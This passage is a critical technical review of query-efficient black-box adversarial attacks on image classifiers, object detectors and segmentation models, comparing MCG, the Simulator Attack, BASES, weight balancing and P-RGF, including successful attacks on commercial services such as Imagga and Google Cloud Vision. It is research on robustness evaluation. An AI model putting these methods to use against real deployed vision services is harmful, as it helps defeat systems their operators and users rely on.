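The Square Attack alone is a weak baseline here because it has no surrogate. A better test is to add the parts of MCG one at a time and measure how often the first perturbation fools the target. Yin and colleagues report these results across several experiments, and the figures agree where the experiments overlap. The table gives the first perturbation's success rate, in per cent, for untargeted attacks on ImageNet.

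| Source of the first perturbation | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | WideResNet-50 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the surrogate | 35.5 | 29.6 | 36.6 | 15.7 |
| Generator, not adapted | 56.8 | 70.0 | 49.5 | 26.4 |
| Generator, adapted through a static surrogate | 57.9 | 70.4 | 50.1 | 26.4 |
| Generator, adapted through a tuned surrogate | 60.1 | 71.3 | 51.3 | 30.0 |

Most of the generator's effect comes from what it learns before the attack begins. Adapting it to each image through a static surrogate adds at most 1.1 percentage points, and tuning the surrogate adds another 0.9 to 3.6. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the test set held at most 500 images, and a gain of 0.9 points is at most four or five images. Yin and colleagues don't report the spread between runs.

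Tuning lowered the average query count from 35.3 to 31.7 on ResNet-18 and from 30.0 to 24.8 on VGG-16, the only two of these targets with available counts. Each reduction is about 9% of the total saving over the Square Attack, close to tuning's share in LeBA and in the hybrid batch attack on an ordinary MNIST target. The saving on ResNet-18 falls to 2.6 queries if the extra query for the clean image is included.

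The choice of transfer attack matters more than fine-tuning the surrogate does. When Yin and colleagues pretrained the generator on examples from DI, a transfer attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, the first perturbation's success rate with a static surrogate was 10 to 24 percentage points higher than with PGD pretraining. On WideResNet-50, a momentum-based transfer attack with no generator succeeded 66.8% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the full method with PGD pretraining.

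It is also unclear how much meta-learning itself contributes. A generator trained only to imitate PGD perturbations fooled ResNet-18 on 35.2% of images and VGG-16 on 46.1%, over 20 points below the meta-trained one. But that generator never trained on the attack loss, so the gap may not come from meta-learning. Since the meta-trained generator gains so little from adapting to each image, ordinary training on the attack loss might work about as well.

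### Unfamiliar classes and a commercial service

In the experiments above, the surrogate and the target were trained on the same dataset. Yin and colleagues also trained the surrogate and generator on CIFAR-10 and attacked CIFAR-100 models, which have entirely different classes. MCG still cut the Square Attack's average query count by 38 to 57%. When they trained the surrogate on five ImageNet classes and the target on five others, the reduction fell to between 9 and 24%. The tuning loss compares the two models' outputs class by class, and they don't explain how they tuned the surrogate when the classes differed.

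They also attacked Imagga, a commercial service that tags photographs using more than 3,000 types of object and returns a confidence score with each tag. They used 100 ImageNet images and allowed 500 queries for each. An attack succeeded if it removed the service's original top three tags.

| Query attack | Success rate (%), alone → with MCG | Queries per success, alone → with MCG |
|---|---|---|
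| Square Attack | 49 → 69 | 50.8 → 13.7 |
| SignHunter | 51 → 82 | 45.3 → 19.5 |
| NES | 44 → 67 | 35.3 → 8.8 |
| CG-Attack | 74 → 81 | 33.5 → 21.4 |

This is good evidence that a generator trained on one public model can transfer to a service the attacker knows very little about. It is weaker evidence about learning from the service's answers, because Yin and colleagues describe adapting the generator through a pretrained ImageNet surrogate but don't mention tuning that surrogate on Imagga's tags.

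### The Simulator Attack

Ma and colleagues based the Simulator Attack on Bandits, a query attack that keeps a running estimate of the target's gradient. In each iteration, Bandits sends two slightly different images to the target and uses the difference in loss to refine the estimate. The Simulator predicts the target's scores for such pairs, so the attack can skip many real queries.

To train it, Ma and colleagues recorded Bandits attacks on 14 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 16 for TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. None of these networks was a later target. Each task contains 100 consecutive query pairs from an attack on one network $f_i$. Write $\ell_i^{a\text{–}b}(\theta)$ for the mean squared difference between the Simulator's raw scores and those of $f_i$ on pairs $a$ to $b$. Meta-training then solves

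$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ell_i^{51\text{–}100}(\theta_i),\quad\text{where } \theta_i \text{ results from 12 gradient steps on } \ell_i^{1\text{–}50}, \text{ starting from } \theta.$$

The training therefore favors a network that predicts the later answers well after brief fine-tuning on the earlier ones, which is its task in the attack. Unlike Reptile, this method differentiates through the 12 fine-tuning steps.

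The attack queries the target twice in each of the first ten iterations, then twice in every fifth iteration. Each time, the attacker fine-tunes the Simulator on the ten latest query pairs, and it queries the Simulator instead of the target in the four iterations in between. A hundred iterations therefore use 56 queries to the target instead of 200.

The measured savings are smaller, presumably because imperfect predictions make the attack take more iterations. The table compares Bandits with the Simulator Attack in untargeted attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. In the last column, each failure counts as 10,000 queries.

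| Target | Euclidean budget 4.6 | Maximum norm 8/255, successes only | Maximum norm 8/255, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet-272 | 151 → 92 | 1,015 → 779 | 1,051 → 1,102 |
| GDAS | 66 → 34 | 391 → 248 | 391 → 258 |
| WideResNet-28 | 107 → 48 | 611 → 466 | 667 → 647 |
| WideResNet-40 | 98 → 51 | 542 → 419 | 551 → 534 |

Under the Euclidean norm, the Simulator Attack and Bandits always succeeded, and the Simulator Attack used roughly half as many queries. The abstract's claim of a reduction by "several orders of magnitude" doesn't match these results. Under the maximum norm, the Simulator Attack failed more often than Bandits. Once failures are counted, it saved almost no queries on two targets and used more than Bandits on a third. On CIFAR-100, however, it saved 20 to 52% of queries under the maximum norm without succeeding less often.

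The failures point to a difference from MCG. A poor surrogate gives MCG a poor starting point, but the query attack then checks its progress against the target. The Simulator Attack updates the image using unchecked predictions in four out of five iterations. In targeted attacks, Ma and colleagues also tried querying the target every third iteration, which raised both the success rate and the average number of queries in all 16 CIFAR comparisons.

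Ma and colleagues compared query counts for differently trained Simulators only on PyramidNet-272 under the Euclidean norm, but they included ordinary training, which MCG's ablation lacks. Bandits averaged 151 queries. A Simulator that started untrained and learned only from the target's answers averaged 105. Ordinary training on the recorded attacks lowered the average to 102, and meta-training lowered it to 92. The untrained Simulator therefore achieved 46 of the 59 queries saved by the meta-trained one, or 78%. The median was 52 for all three Simulators, so prior training mainly helped on difficult images, and the largest number of queries for any image fell from 1,470 to 834.

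Some of the saving may come from taking more steps per query, rather than from the untrained network learning to imitate the target. Bandits carries its gradient estimate over from one iteration to the next, so the image keeps moving in a useful direction during the simulated iterations even if the predictions are worthless. Repeating the last estimate for four steps without the Simulator would show how much of the saving comes from the extra steps.

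*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) gives better evidence that a model can learn usefully from scratch. Its attack, RIBA, has the same nested structure as MCG but needs no surrogate and no pretraining. For each image, a small network with six hidden units learns from the target's scores so far to predict how well a perturbation will work. The attacker then follows that network's gradient to improve a distribution of perturbations, draws a new one and sends it to the target. Against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, RIBA averaged 107 queries and the Square Attack 147, and both succeeded on every image. RIBA achieved this 27% reduction by learning only from the target's answers, whereas MCG, with a generator trained in advance, achieved reductions of 82 to 83% on other CIFAR-10 models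 at the same budget.

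## Searching over the weights of an ensemble

An attacker with many pretrained surrogates can leave the models unchanged and adjust only their weights in the ensemble. With 20 surrogates, that means updating only 20 numbers. BASES (Cai et al., 2022) uses this approach. In targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, it needed about three or fewer queries per image, while earlier attacks that combined surrogates with queries had needed hundreds. But the weights change little in so few queries, so it's unclear how much of the success comes from adjusting them.

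### One weight at a time

BASES solves the general bilevel problem with the ensemble weights $w$ as the outer variable:

$$\min_{w}\; L\big(f_T(x+\delta^*(w)),\,y^*\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*(w)=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,L(f_i(x+\delta),y^*).$$

For the outer problem, the attacker uses coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time:

1. The attacker sets every weight to $1/N$, runs ten PGD steps and sends the image to the target.
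2. If the attack fails, the attacker picks the next surrogate $i$ and makes two copies of the weights, one with $w_i+\eta$ and one with $w_i-\eta$. The attacker then rescales each copy so that its weights sum to one.
3. The attacker runs PGD with each copy and sends both images to the target.
4. The attacker keeps the weights and the perturbation that gave the lower target loss, and returns to step 2 with the next surrogate.

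The attack stops when the target returns the chosen class or the attacker has used 50 queries. Suppose the first image has a margin loss of 0.8 on the target. Raising the weight of a VGG-16 surrogate gives an image with a loss of 0.3, and lowering it gives an image with a loss of 1.1. The attacker keeps the higher weight, moves to the next surrogate, and repeats this until a loss falls below zero.

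The rescaling in step 2 doesn't change the image, because it multiplies the whole ensemble loss by a constant and PGD uses only the signs of the gradient. Its only effect is to keep $\eta$ in proportion to the weights during later updates.

The starting point of each PGD run matters more. The published algorithm passes the kept perturbation to the next run, so PGD appears to continue from there instead of restarting from the clean image. If so, each weight update also gives the image ten more steps of optimisation.

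### Losses, logits and probabilities

The attacker can combine surrogates at three points in the calculation. BASES adds up their losses. The alternatives are to average their raw scores, called logits, or their probabilities, and compute one loss from the average:

$$\sum_i w_i L(f_i(x),y^*),\qquad L\Big(\sum_i w_i f_i(x),\,y^*\Big),\qquad L\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{softmax}(f_i(x)),\,y^*\Big).$$

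Suppose two surrogates have equal weights and the margin loss stops decreasing once the chosen class leads by $\kappa=5$. Surrogate A puts the chosen class "cat" ahead of "dog" by 12, while surrogate B still has "dog" ahead by 4. The averaged logits put "cat" ahead by 4, which looks like a success even though B isn't fooled. If each surrogate has its own loss, A contributes no gradient because its lead exceeds 5, so PGD follows only B's gradient. A's weight then has no effect until its lead falls below 5.

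If every surrogate has the same strongest rival class and none has reached the limit, the first two formulas give identical results, so they should perform similarly. In a test with 100 images, 20 surrogates and a VGG-19 target, Cai and colleagues found that weighting the losses worked as well as weighting the logits or probabilities, or somewhat better. Earlier work on momentum attacks had favoured logits. In the same VGG-19 test, the margin loss, which BASES uses, performed about as well as cross-entropy.

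They tuned the PGD step size on the same 100 images. The perturbation budget was 16 levels out of 255, so ten steps of 1.6 levels could just reach the limit. Of the sizes they tried, 4.8 levels worked best, partly because more pixel values ended up at the edge of the budget.

### Three queries per image

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet images from a 2017 NeurIPS competition, each with an assigned target class. To measure what the search adds to a good starting image, Cai and colleagues also sent the image made with equal weights to the target model and ran the Square Attack wherever that image failed. They allowed this combination up to 500 queries per image and BASES up to 50.

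| Target | Equal weights, then Square Attack: success (%) | Average queries | BASES: success (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 64.7 | 34.1 | 95.9 | 3.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.8 | 24.5 | 99.4 | 1.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 84.3 | 24.7 | 99.7 | 1.8 |

The first adversarial image, made with equal weights, succeeded for 54% of images against VGG-19 and 75.5% against DenseNet-121. On the DenseNet-121 images where it failed, BASES went on to succeed on almost all, while the Square Attack succeeded on 33.9% and took 238 queries on average. Generating another image from the surrogates was clearly better than searching randomly over pixels, but this doesn't show that the new images needed new weights.

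The surrogates were also unusually similar to the targets. The 20 models included VGG-13 and VGG-16 for the VGG-19 target, DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-201 for the DenseNet-121 target, and ResNeXt-101 for the ResNeXt-50 target. An attacker who recognised the target's model family could have given those models most of the weight from the start.

Cai and colleagues compared ensembles of 4, 10 and 20 surrogates on 100 images and found that larger ensembles succeeded more often. Fifty queries allow six full passes over four weights but barely more than one pass over 20, so the larger ensemble did better even though it searched each weight far less. With four surrogates, BASES still beat TREMBA, an attack that searches the input space of a trained perturbation generator, when both had only a few queries, but TREMBA overtook it with more queries. One would expect this if the weights of four models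 offer too few search directions for some images.

In the same experiment, Cai and colleagues tested the search itself by giving the attacker the target's parameters, which allowed exact gradient updates of all the weights at once. They found results similar to those from updating one weight at a time with queries, and concluded that coordinate descent is as good as a full gradient update. The results could also be similar because the weight changes mattered little in either method and both gained from further PGD steps.

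The choice of target class made surprisingly little difference. When Cai and colleagues attacked DenseNet-121 on 100 images, they reached 100% success with an average of 1.02 queries for the second most likely class, and 97% with 2.20 for the least likely one. The median was one query for both, so the starting ensemble could produce even the least likely class for at least half of the successful images.

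### The comparison with the Simulator Attack

The largest reported reductions in queries come from a comparison with Ma and colleagues' Simulator Attack on TinyImageNet. Each cell gives the average number of queries, with the success rate in brackets.

| Target | Simulator, targeted | BASES, targeted | Simulator, untargeted | BASES, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 1,959 (89.8%) | 1.5 (100%) | 811 (99.4%) | 1.0 (100%) |
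| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 2,558 (84.9%) | 2.0 (100%) | 1,380 (96.8%) | 1.0 (100%) |
| ResNeXt-101 (64×4d) | 2,488 (83.9%) | 2.0 (100%) | 1,445 (97.9%) | 1.0 (100%) |

The untargeted attack had complete success with an average of 1.0 queries, so the first image nearly always worked, before BASES had changed any weight. Cai and colleagues describe the attack as 811 to 1,445 times more query-efficient than the Simulator, but a static ensemble would have achieved practically the same reduction in queries. BASES used the gradients of 16 pretrained networks directly, whereas the Simulator only learns to imitate such networks' outputs. The comparison is good evidence for using surrogate gradients when they are available, but we can learn almost nothing from it about adapting the weights.

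The same objection applies less strongly to the comparison with GFCS, the static-surrogate attack by Lord and colleagues. Cai and colleagues gave GFCS the same 20 surrogates and retuned its step size. They attribute BASES's advantage to using all 20 models for every query, whereas GFCS uses one. BASES also had the highest success rate on the first query, which again comes before any search.

The attack needs few queries, but each one takes about 18 seconds of computation because PGD has to run through the whole ensemble for every image sent. A three-query attack takes about a minute, and a failed 50-query attack takes about 15 minutes.

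### How far the weights can move

With 20 surrogates, every weight starts at 0.05, and Cai and colleagues set the step $\eta$ to 0.005, a tenth of that. The first of the 50 queries uses the equal weights. The other 49 allow at most 24 updates at two queries each, enough to update all 20 weights once and four of them a second time.

If we ignore the rescaling, sixteen weights can therefore end at 0.045 or 0.055, and four can reach 0.04 or 0.06. No surrogate can have more than one and a half times the weight of another, so BASES can't concentrate on the two VGG surrogates when it attacks VGG-19, even if every query result supports doing so.

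Most attacks stop long before this. If the published averages cover only successful attacks, as those for the Square Attack combination do, the figures imply that images which failed at first and later succeeded took about four queries in total for DenseNet-121 and five or six for VGG-19. That is roughly two updates, which leave 18 of the 20 weights in the same proportions as at the start. In the test with the least likely target class, no successful attack took more than 15 queries, so at most seven weights had changed, each by a tenth.

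A simple case shows how little this alters the gradient. Suppose that the 20 surrogate gradients all have the same length and are orthogonal, which is close to what Liu and colleagues measured for five ImageNet models. Changing one weight from 0.05 to 0.055 turns the ensemble gradient by

$$\arccos\frac{20\times 0.05^2+0.05\times 0.005}{\sqrt{20\times 0.05^2}\,\sqrt{19\times 0.05^2+0.055^2}}\approx 1.2^\circ.$$

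All 24 updates together turn the gradient by at most about 7 degrees. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's components. If the components are roughly normally distributed, a turn of 1.2 degrees flips about 0.7% of the signs, and a turn of 7 degrees flips about 4%. These small differences can grow over successive PGD steps, because each step changes the point at which the attacker computes the next gradient. So a tiny change in weights could produce a noticeably different image, but there is no reason to expect a large and systematic shift towards the target.

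The supplement gives evidence that weights can matter. Cai and colleagues plotted the target's loss for all possible weightings of three surrogates, a VGG-16, a ResNet-18 and a SqueezeNet. In the examples shown, some weightings fooled the target while others, sometimes including equal weights, did not. But the plots include weightings that ignore a surrogate or use only one, whereas the search with 20 surrogates stays close to equal weights.

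### Separating the weights from the extra steps

A second or third query might succeed where the first failed for at least three other reasons: PGD has had more steps, the attacker has had more attempts, and step 4 discards whichever of two images did worse on the target. Discarding the worse image uses the target's answers, but it would help just as much if the two images differed for some reason other than the ensemble weights used to make them.

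Extra steps alone can greatly increase the success rate of targeted attacks. In their 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues ran transfer attacks on a DenseNet-201 for longer than the usual 40 steps, with no feedback from the target. One attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. The images fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success on the target kept improving long afterwards. BASES sends its first image after ten steps. If PGD continues between queries, an image that succeeds after two updates has had 30 steps.

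A proper control would keep the weights at 0.05, continue PGD in the same way, and send an image to the target after every ten steps. A second control would change the weights at random, which would vary the images without using the target's responses to choose the weights. Cai and colleagues' paper and supplement include neither control. Their code repository lists one script for searching the weights by queries and another for learning them with white-box access, but none for fixed weights.

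The closest substitute for a fixed-weight control is a test of the step size $\eta$. Cai and colleagues varied $\eta$ from 0.001 to 0.02 on VGG-19 and found that performance barely changed. At the smallest setting, an update moves a weight from 0.05 to 0.051, so this setting comes close to a fixed-weight control. At the largest, an update changes the same weight by 40%. If the improvement came mainly from finding better weights, a twentyfold change in step size should affect the result. Five different orderings of the surrogates also gave nearly identical results, although most attacks end before the search has reached more than a few models. Both tests used only 100 images, so they could easily miss a modest contribution from the weights.

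Later rankings compare whole attacks, so they don't settle the matter. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, BASES kept a high success rate even at very small perturbation budgets, but so did P-RGF, which never changes its surrogate. *RobustBlack* uses BASES as a representative hybrid attack in its study of hardened targets, which are harder to attack with any ensemble of ordinary models.

### Targets that return only a label

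Top-class labels often don't show which of two weightings is better, so Cai and colleagues run the hard-label search in advance on a VGG-19 model they hold. The search continues for the full number of queries, even after an image succeeds, and they store every image. The attacker then sends the stored images to the real target in order until one works.

This version doesn't adapt to its target. The target's answers determine only when to stop, so the sequence would be the same for any target. The stored images can still fool other models, which is slight evidence against the idea that the search finds weights specific to one target. This result fits better with the view that the process produces a series of varied or increasingly optimised images, several of which are worth trying.

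Cai and colleagues also tested BASES on the Google Cloud Vision labelling service in 2022. The untargeted attack succeeded on 91% of images with an average of 2.9 queries. Because the attackers did not know the service's models or labels, this is useful evidence about how well the ensemble transfers. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the weights, because images made with equal weights already succeeded more than 94% of the time in untargeted attacks on the three ImageNet targets.

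### Surrogates whose losses differ in scale

Equal weights are a reasonable start for classifiers, whose losses have similar sizes, but they can be a very poor start for object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object in an image. Each detector has its own training loss, with different terms for the labels and box positions. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) found that YOLOv3's loss in a targeted attack was nearly 60 times that of Faster R-CNN, another common detector, so with equal weights Faster R-CNN has almost no influence on PGD's updates.

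Their remedy, called weight balancing, sets each weight in inverse proportion to the surrogate's current loss. Writing $L_i$ for the loss of surrogate $i$ on the input image and target output,

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N}L_j}{N\,L_i},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \alpha_i L_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}L_j .$$

If the two losses are 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, so each detector contributes 30.5 to the total. These weights don't sum to one, but only their ratio affects the direction of the gradient.

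Balancing the losses doesn't necessarily balance the gradients that PGD follows. For example, adding a constant to one detector's loss would change its weight under this formula but not its gradient. The formula works best when a larger loss also means a proportionally larger gradient.

Balancing sets the weights without querying the target. The second stage then uses queries to adjust them. As in BASES, the attacker raises or lowers one $\alpha_i$ at a time, crafts a new image for each value and keeps the value that gives the lowest target loss.

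### Balancing and searching, tested separately

Cai and colleagues switched each stage on and off in targeted attacks on 500 street and household scenes from the Pascal VOC dataset. The attack had to make the detector report a chosen object, absent from its original output, in place of an existing one. The surrogates were Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, the perturbation budget was 10 levels out of 255, and the search could use five queries. The table gives success rates in per cent.

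| Weights | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox | FreeAnchor | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, no search | 11.6 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 5.6 |
| Equal, then search | 24.3 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 31.0 | 15.4 |
| Balanced, no search | 30.9 | 33.4 | 27.2 | 36.0 | 12.2 |
| Balanced, then search | 53.2 | 56.6 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 29.0 |

Averaged over the five targets, success rose from 10% to 28% with balancing alone, to 24% with the search alone and to 49% with both. The pattern held at larger budgets, on the COCO dataset, and when a transformer-based detector, Deformable DETR, replaced YOLOv3 as a surrogate. At a budget of 20 levels, the new surrogate pair's success rate rose from 9% with neither stage to 41% with balancing, 37% with the search and 72% with both.

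Faster R-CNN alone averaged a 29% success rate on the same targets. Adding YOLOv3 with equal weights cut this by two thirds, and balancing the pair brought it back to about the same level. The ensemble improved on the single surrogate only with the search.

The search, however, lacks the same control as BASES. The attacker gets five attempts in rows with the search but only one in rows without it. Five queries allow two updates, one for each detector's weight. Cai and colleagues compare the attack with an earlier method of their own, which also sends up to five images, built from five different attack plans, but keeps the surrogate weights in a fixed ratio of four to one. The earlier method averaged 27%. But a ratio of four is far too small to correct a sixtyfold difference in loss, so the comparison doesn't show what five attempts with well-balanced fixed weights would achieve.

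Reweighting two surrogates should raise the attack's success on one and lower it on the other, and balancing had this effect.

| Weights | Success on Faster R-CNN (%) | Success on YOLOv3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, no search | 27.9 | 91.5 |
| Equal, then search | 61.4 | 99.4 |
| Balanced, no search | 71.1 | 85.7 |
| Balanced, then search | 86.0 | 96.9 |

The search improved success on both surrogates at once, with or without balancing. After the search, the attack fooled Faster R-CNN more often than an attack on Faster R-CNN alone, which succeeded 74.7% of the time. Better weights are unlikely to explain this, because no weighting gives a model more influence than using it alone. Further optimisation or repeated attempts would easily explain it.

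Adding surrogates also helped. With balancing and five queries, increasing the ensemble from two detectors to five raised success on RetinaNet from 53.2% to 68.9% and on DETR from 29.0% to 53.2%. Most of the improvement from querying came in the first two steps of the search, and success levelled off as the number of queries approached ten.

### Segmentation models

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, such as "road" or "building". Cai and colleagues used segmentation surrogates that all train on cross-entropy and have losses of similar size, so balancing matters little and the results mainly reflect the search. They attacked street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset with a budget of 8 levels and tried to turn the largest region in each image into its least likely class. The table shows the percentage of pixels in that region that received the chosen class, before the search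 and after 20 queries.

| Target | Two surrogates | Five surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 52.2 → 84.0 | 52.2 → 92.9 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 48.0 → 82.7 | 51.8 → 89.0 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 12.3 → 51.8 | 23.9 → 69.1 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 10.6 → 47.0 | 16.1 → 69.7 |

These are large improvements, and two surrogates with a search beat five surrogates without a search on every target. Each weight can also change far more with two surrogates than with 20, so reweighting could plausibly contribute more here than in the ImageNet experiments.

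Even so, the surrogates show the same sign of unfinished optimisation. An attack using only the segmentation model FCN, with no queries, changed just 69.5% of the chosen pixels on FCN itself. Adding a second surrogate and running the search for 20 queries raised FCN's figure to 84.6%. The first attack had put all its weight on FCN, so it evidently stopped well short of what PGD could achieve. Some of the improvement on the targets probably comes from making up that shortfall.

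The search had less room to improve untargeted attacks. Without it, six surrogates cut the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 77–79% on clean Cityscapes images to 4–5%, where lower overlap means a stronger attack. Searching with 20 queries reduced the overlap to 1–1.6%.

On Pascal VOC, the choice of surrogate mattered more than the search. The six surrogates first used ResNet-50 as their *backbone*, the part of the network that extracts features, while two of the targets used the deeper ResNet-101. Cai and colleagues then rebuilt the surrogates with ResNet-101. The table gives the remaining overlap in per cent.

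| Surrogate backbone | Weight search | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 24.28 | 24.63 |
| ResNet-50 | 20 queries | 18.07 | 17.61 |
| ResNet-101 | none | 12.49 | 12.35 |
| ResNet-101 | 20 queries | 4.04 | 3.32 |

Changing the backbone without any search achieved more than 20 queries did with the original surrogates. The same pattern had appeared in the hybrid batch attack with robust surrogates. The search also removed a larger share of the remaining overlap when the backbones matched, about 70% compared with about 27% when they didn't.

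Searching the ensemble weights did little against a model whose task none of the surrogates performed. Cai and colleagues searched the ensemble weights of two detectors to attack RetinaNet and also tested each image on PSPNet, a segmentation model. Success on RetinaNet rose during the search, but success on PSPNet stayed low. An ensemble of two segmentation models had the opposite problem, and its success on the detector stayed near zero. When they combined all four surrogates, a single perturbation of at most 10 levels reached 60 to 70% success on both tasks.

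## Fitting a coefficient to a surrogate's gradient or loss

An attacker can also keep the surrogates and their ensemble weights fixed and use the target's answers only to decide how much to rely on them. P-RGF fits a coefficient that sets how closely the attack follows a surrogate's gradient, while P-BO fits one that scales a surrogate's loss. In the hard-label setting, Prior-OPT measures a separate coefficient for each of several surrogates. Such a coefficient takes few queries to estimate and can fall to zero if the surrogate is useless.

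### Mixing one gradient with random directions

P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free), from Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, extends a query attack called RGF. At each step, RGF draws $q$ random directions $u_i$ of length 1, moves the image a tiny distance $\sigma$ along each one, and estimates the gradient of the target's loss $L$ as

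$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x)}{\sigma}\,u_i .$$

Each fraction is the slope of the loss along one direction. P-RGF tilts these directions towards the surrogate's gradient. Let $v$ be that gradient scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ its cosine with the target's gradient $g_T$. The attacker uses

$$u_i=\sqrt{\lambda}\,v+\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,\xi_i,$$

where $\xi_i$ is a random direction at right angles to $v$. With $\lambda=1$ the attack follows the surrogate alone, and with $\lambda=1/D$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values, it's equivalent to plain RGF.

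The best $\lambda$ depends on $\alpha=v^\top g_T/\|g_T\|$, which the attacker has to estimate. The numerator is the slope of the target's loss along $v$, and takes one query beyond the one for the current image. If the slope is negative, the attacker reverses $v$. For the denominator, the attacker measures the slope along $S$ further random directions $w_s$. A random direction captures on average $1/D$ of the gradient's squared length, so

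$$\|g_T\|\approx\sqrt{\frac{D}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big(\frac{L(x+\sigma w_s)-L(x)}{\sigma}\Big)^2}.$$

Cheng and colleagues used ten directions and repeated this measurement only every tenth step. With ten directions, the estimated length is typically off by about a fifth, which is accurate enough to choose a single coefficient.

PGD uses only the direction of the estimate, so they judge $\hat g$ after multiplying it by the best possible constant $b$:

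$$\min_b \mathbb{E}\|g_T-b\hat g\|^2=\|g_T\|^2-\frac{(g_T^\top\mathbb{E}\hat g)^2}{\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2}=\|g_T\|^2\,(1-F(\lambda)).$$

$F(\lambda)$ is roughly the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient. Writing $c=(1-\lambda)/(D-1)$ for the share of the sampling that goes to each other direction,

$$F(\lambda)=\frac{A^2}{(1-\frac1q)B+\frac1q A},\quad A=\lambda\alpha^2+c(1-\alpha^2),\quad B=\lambda^2\alpha^2+c^2(1-\alpha^2).$$

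Maximising $F$ gives the optimal coefficient:

$$\lambda^*=\begin{cases}0 & \alpha^2\le\frac{1}{D+2q-2}\\[4pt] \dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\big(\alpha^2(D+2q-2)-1\big)}{2\alpha^2Dq-\alpha^4D(D+2q-2)-1} & \text{in between}\\[8pt] 1 & \alpha^2\ge\frac{2q-1}{D+2q-2}\end{cases}$$

Inception-V3 takes 299 by 299 colour images, so $D=268{,}203$. With the 50 directions that Cheng and colleagues used, $\lambda^*$ is 0 for cosines up to 0.0019 and reaches 1 at only 0.0192. Above that, the attacker steps along the surrogate's gradient and skips the 50 queries.

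### What a small cosine is worth

Suya and colleagues had dropped the idea of following the surrogate's gradients because their cosine similarity with the target's gradients was close to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Yet P-RGF, which uses a surrogate's gradient, cut the average number of queries on Inception-V3 from 1,309 to 745. A surrogate's gradient can help even when it is nearly orthogonal to the true gradient, because the attacker would otherwise use a random estimate that is also nearly orthogonal to it.

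In $D$ dimensions, $q$ random directions capture on average about $q/D$ of the gradient's squared length. The resulting estimate has a cosine of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{D+q-1}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{q}{D}},$$

which for Inception-V3 and 50 directions is 0.014. To match a surrogate with a cosine of 0.05, the attacker would need $0.05^2\times 268{,}203\approx 670$ random directions, at one query each. The table gives the number of random directions that match a given surrogate cosine.

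| Surrogate cosine | MNIST, $D=784$ | CIFAR-10, $D=3{,}072$ | Inception-V3, $D=268{,}203$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | under 1 | under 1 | 27 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 8 | 672 |
| 0.10 | 8 | 31 | 2,709 |
| 0.20 | 33 | 128 | 11,175 |

So a cosine that barely helps on MNIST can save hundreds of queries on a large photograph. Cheng and colleagues ran their attack on ImageNet, which explains part of the disagreement.

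The choice of surrogate probably explains some of the rest. Suya and colleagues' CIFAR-10 surrogates were small LeNets. Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024) used a WideResNet surrogate in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, and P-RGF cut the average number of queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 from 232 to 55. Local gradients also helped in targeted attacks, which Suya and colleagues had left as an open question. The targeted success rate within 1,000 queries on the same model rose from 47.6% to 72.2%.

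A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.05 to the target's doesn't save 670 queries at every step, because the surrogate tends to repeat the same error as long as its gradient changes little. The errors of random estimates differ from step to step and partly cancel, while the part along the target's gradient accumulates. If the target's gradient were constant, 670 random queries spread over the whole attack would give a direction as accurate as the surrogate's. In practice the target's gradient changes as the attack alters the image, so a surrogate that tracks these changes saves more queries than that calculation suggests.

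The surrogate's gradient seems to track the target's less well as the attack goes on. Cheng and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between the two gradients fell over the course of the P-RGF attacks, and that $\lambda^*$ fell with it.

### Fixed and fitted coefficients in P-RGF

Cheng and colleagues also ran P-RGF with $\lambda$ fixed, which allows a comparison that separates the benefit of fitting the coefficient from the benefit of the surrogate itself. They ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-152 surrogate, up to 10,000 queries per image, and the same Euclidean budget that LeBA later used. The table gives average queries per successful attack. Success rates were between 96.5% and 99.8%.

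| Attack | Inception-V3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF, no surrogate | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| P-RGF, $\lambda=0.5$ | 1,119 | 710 | 635 |
| P-RGF, $\lambda=0.05$ | 1,021 | 624 | 511 |
| P-RGF, fitted $\lambda$ | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| Averaging, equal weights | 958 | 528 | 485 |
| Averaging, fitted weights | 735 | 320 | 250 |

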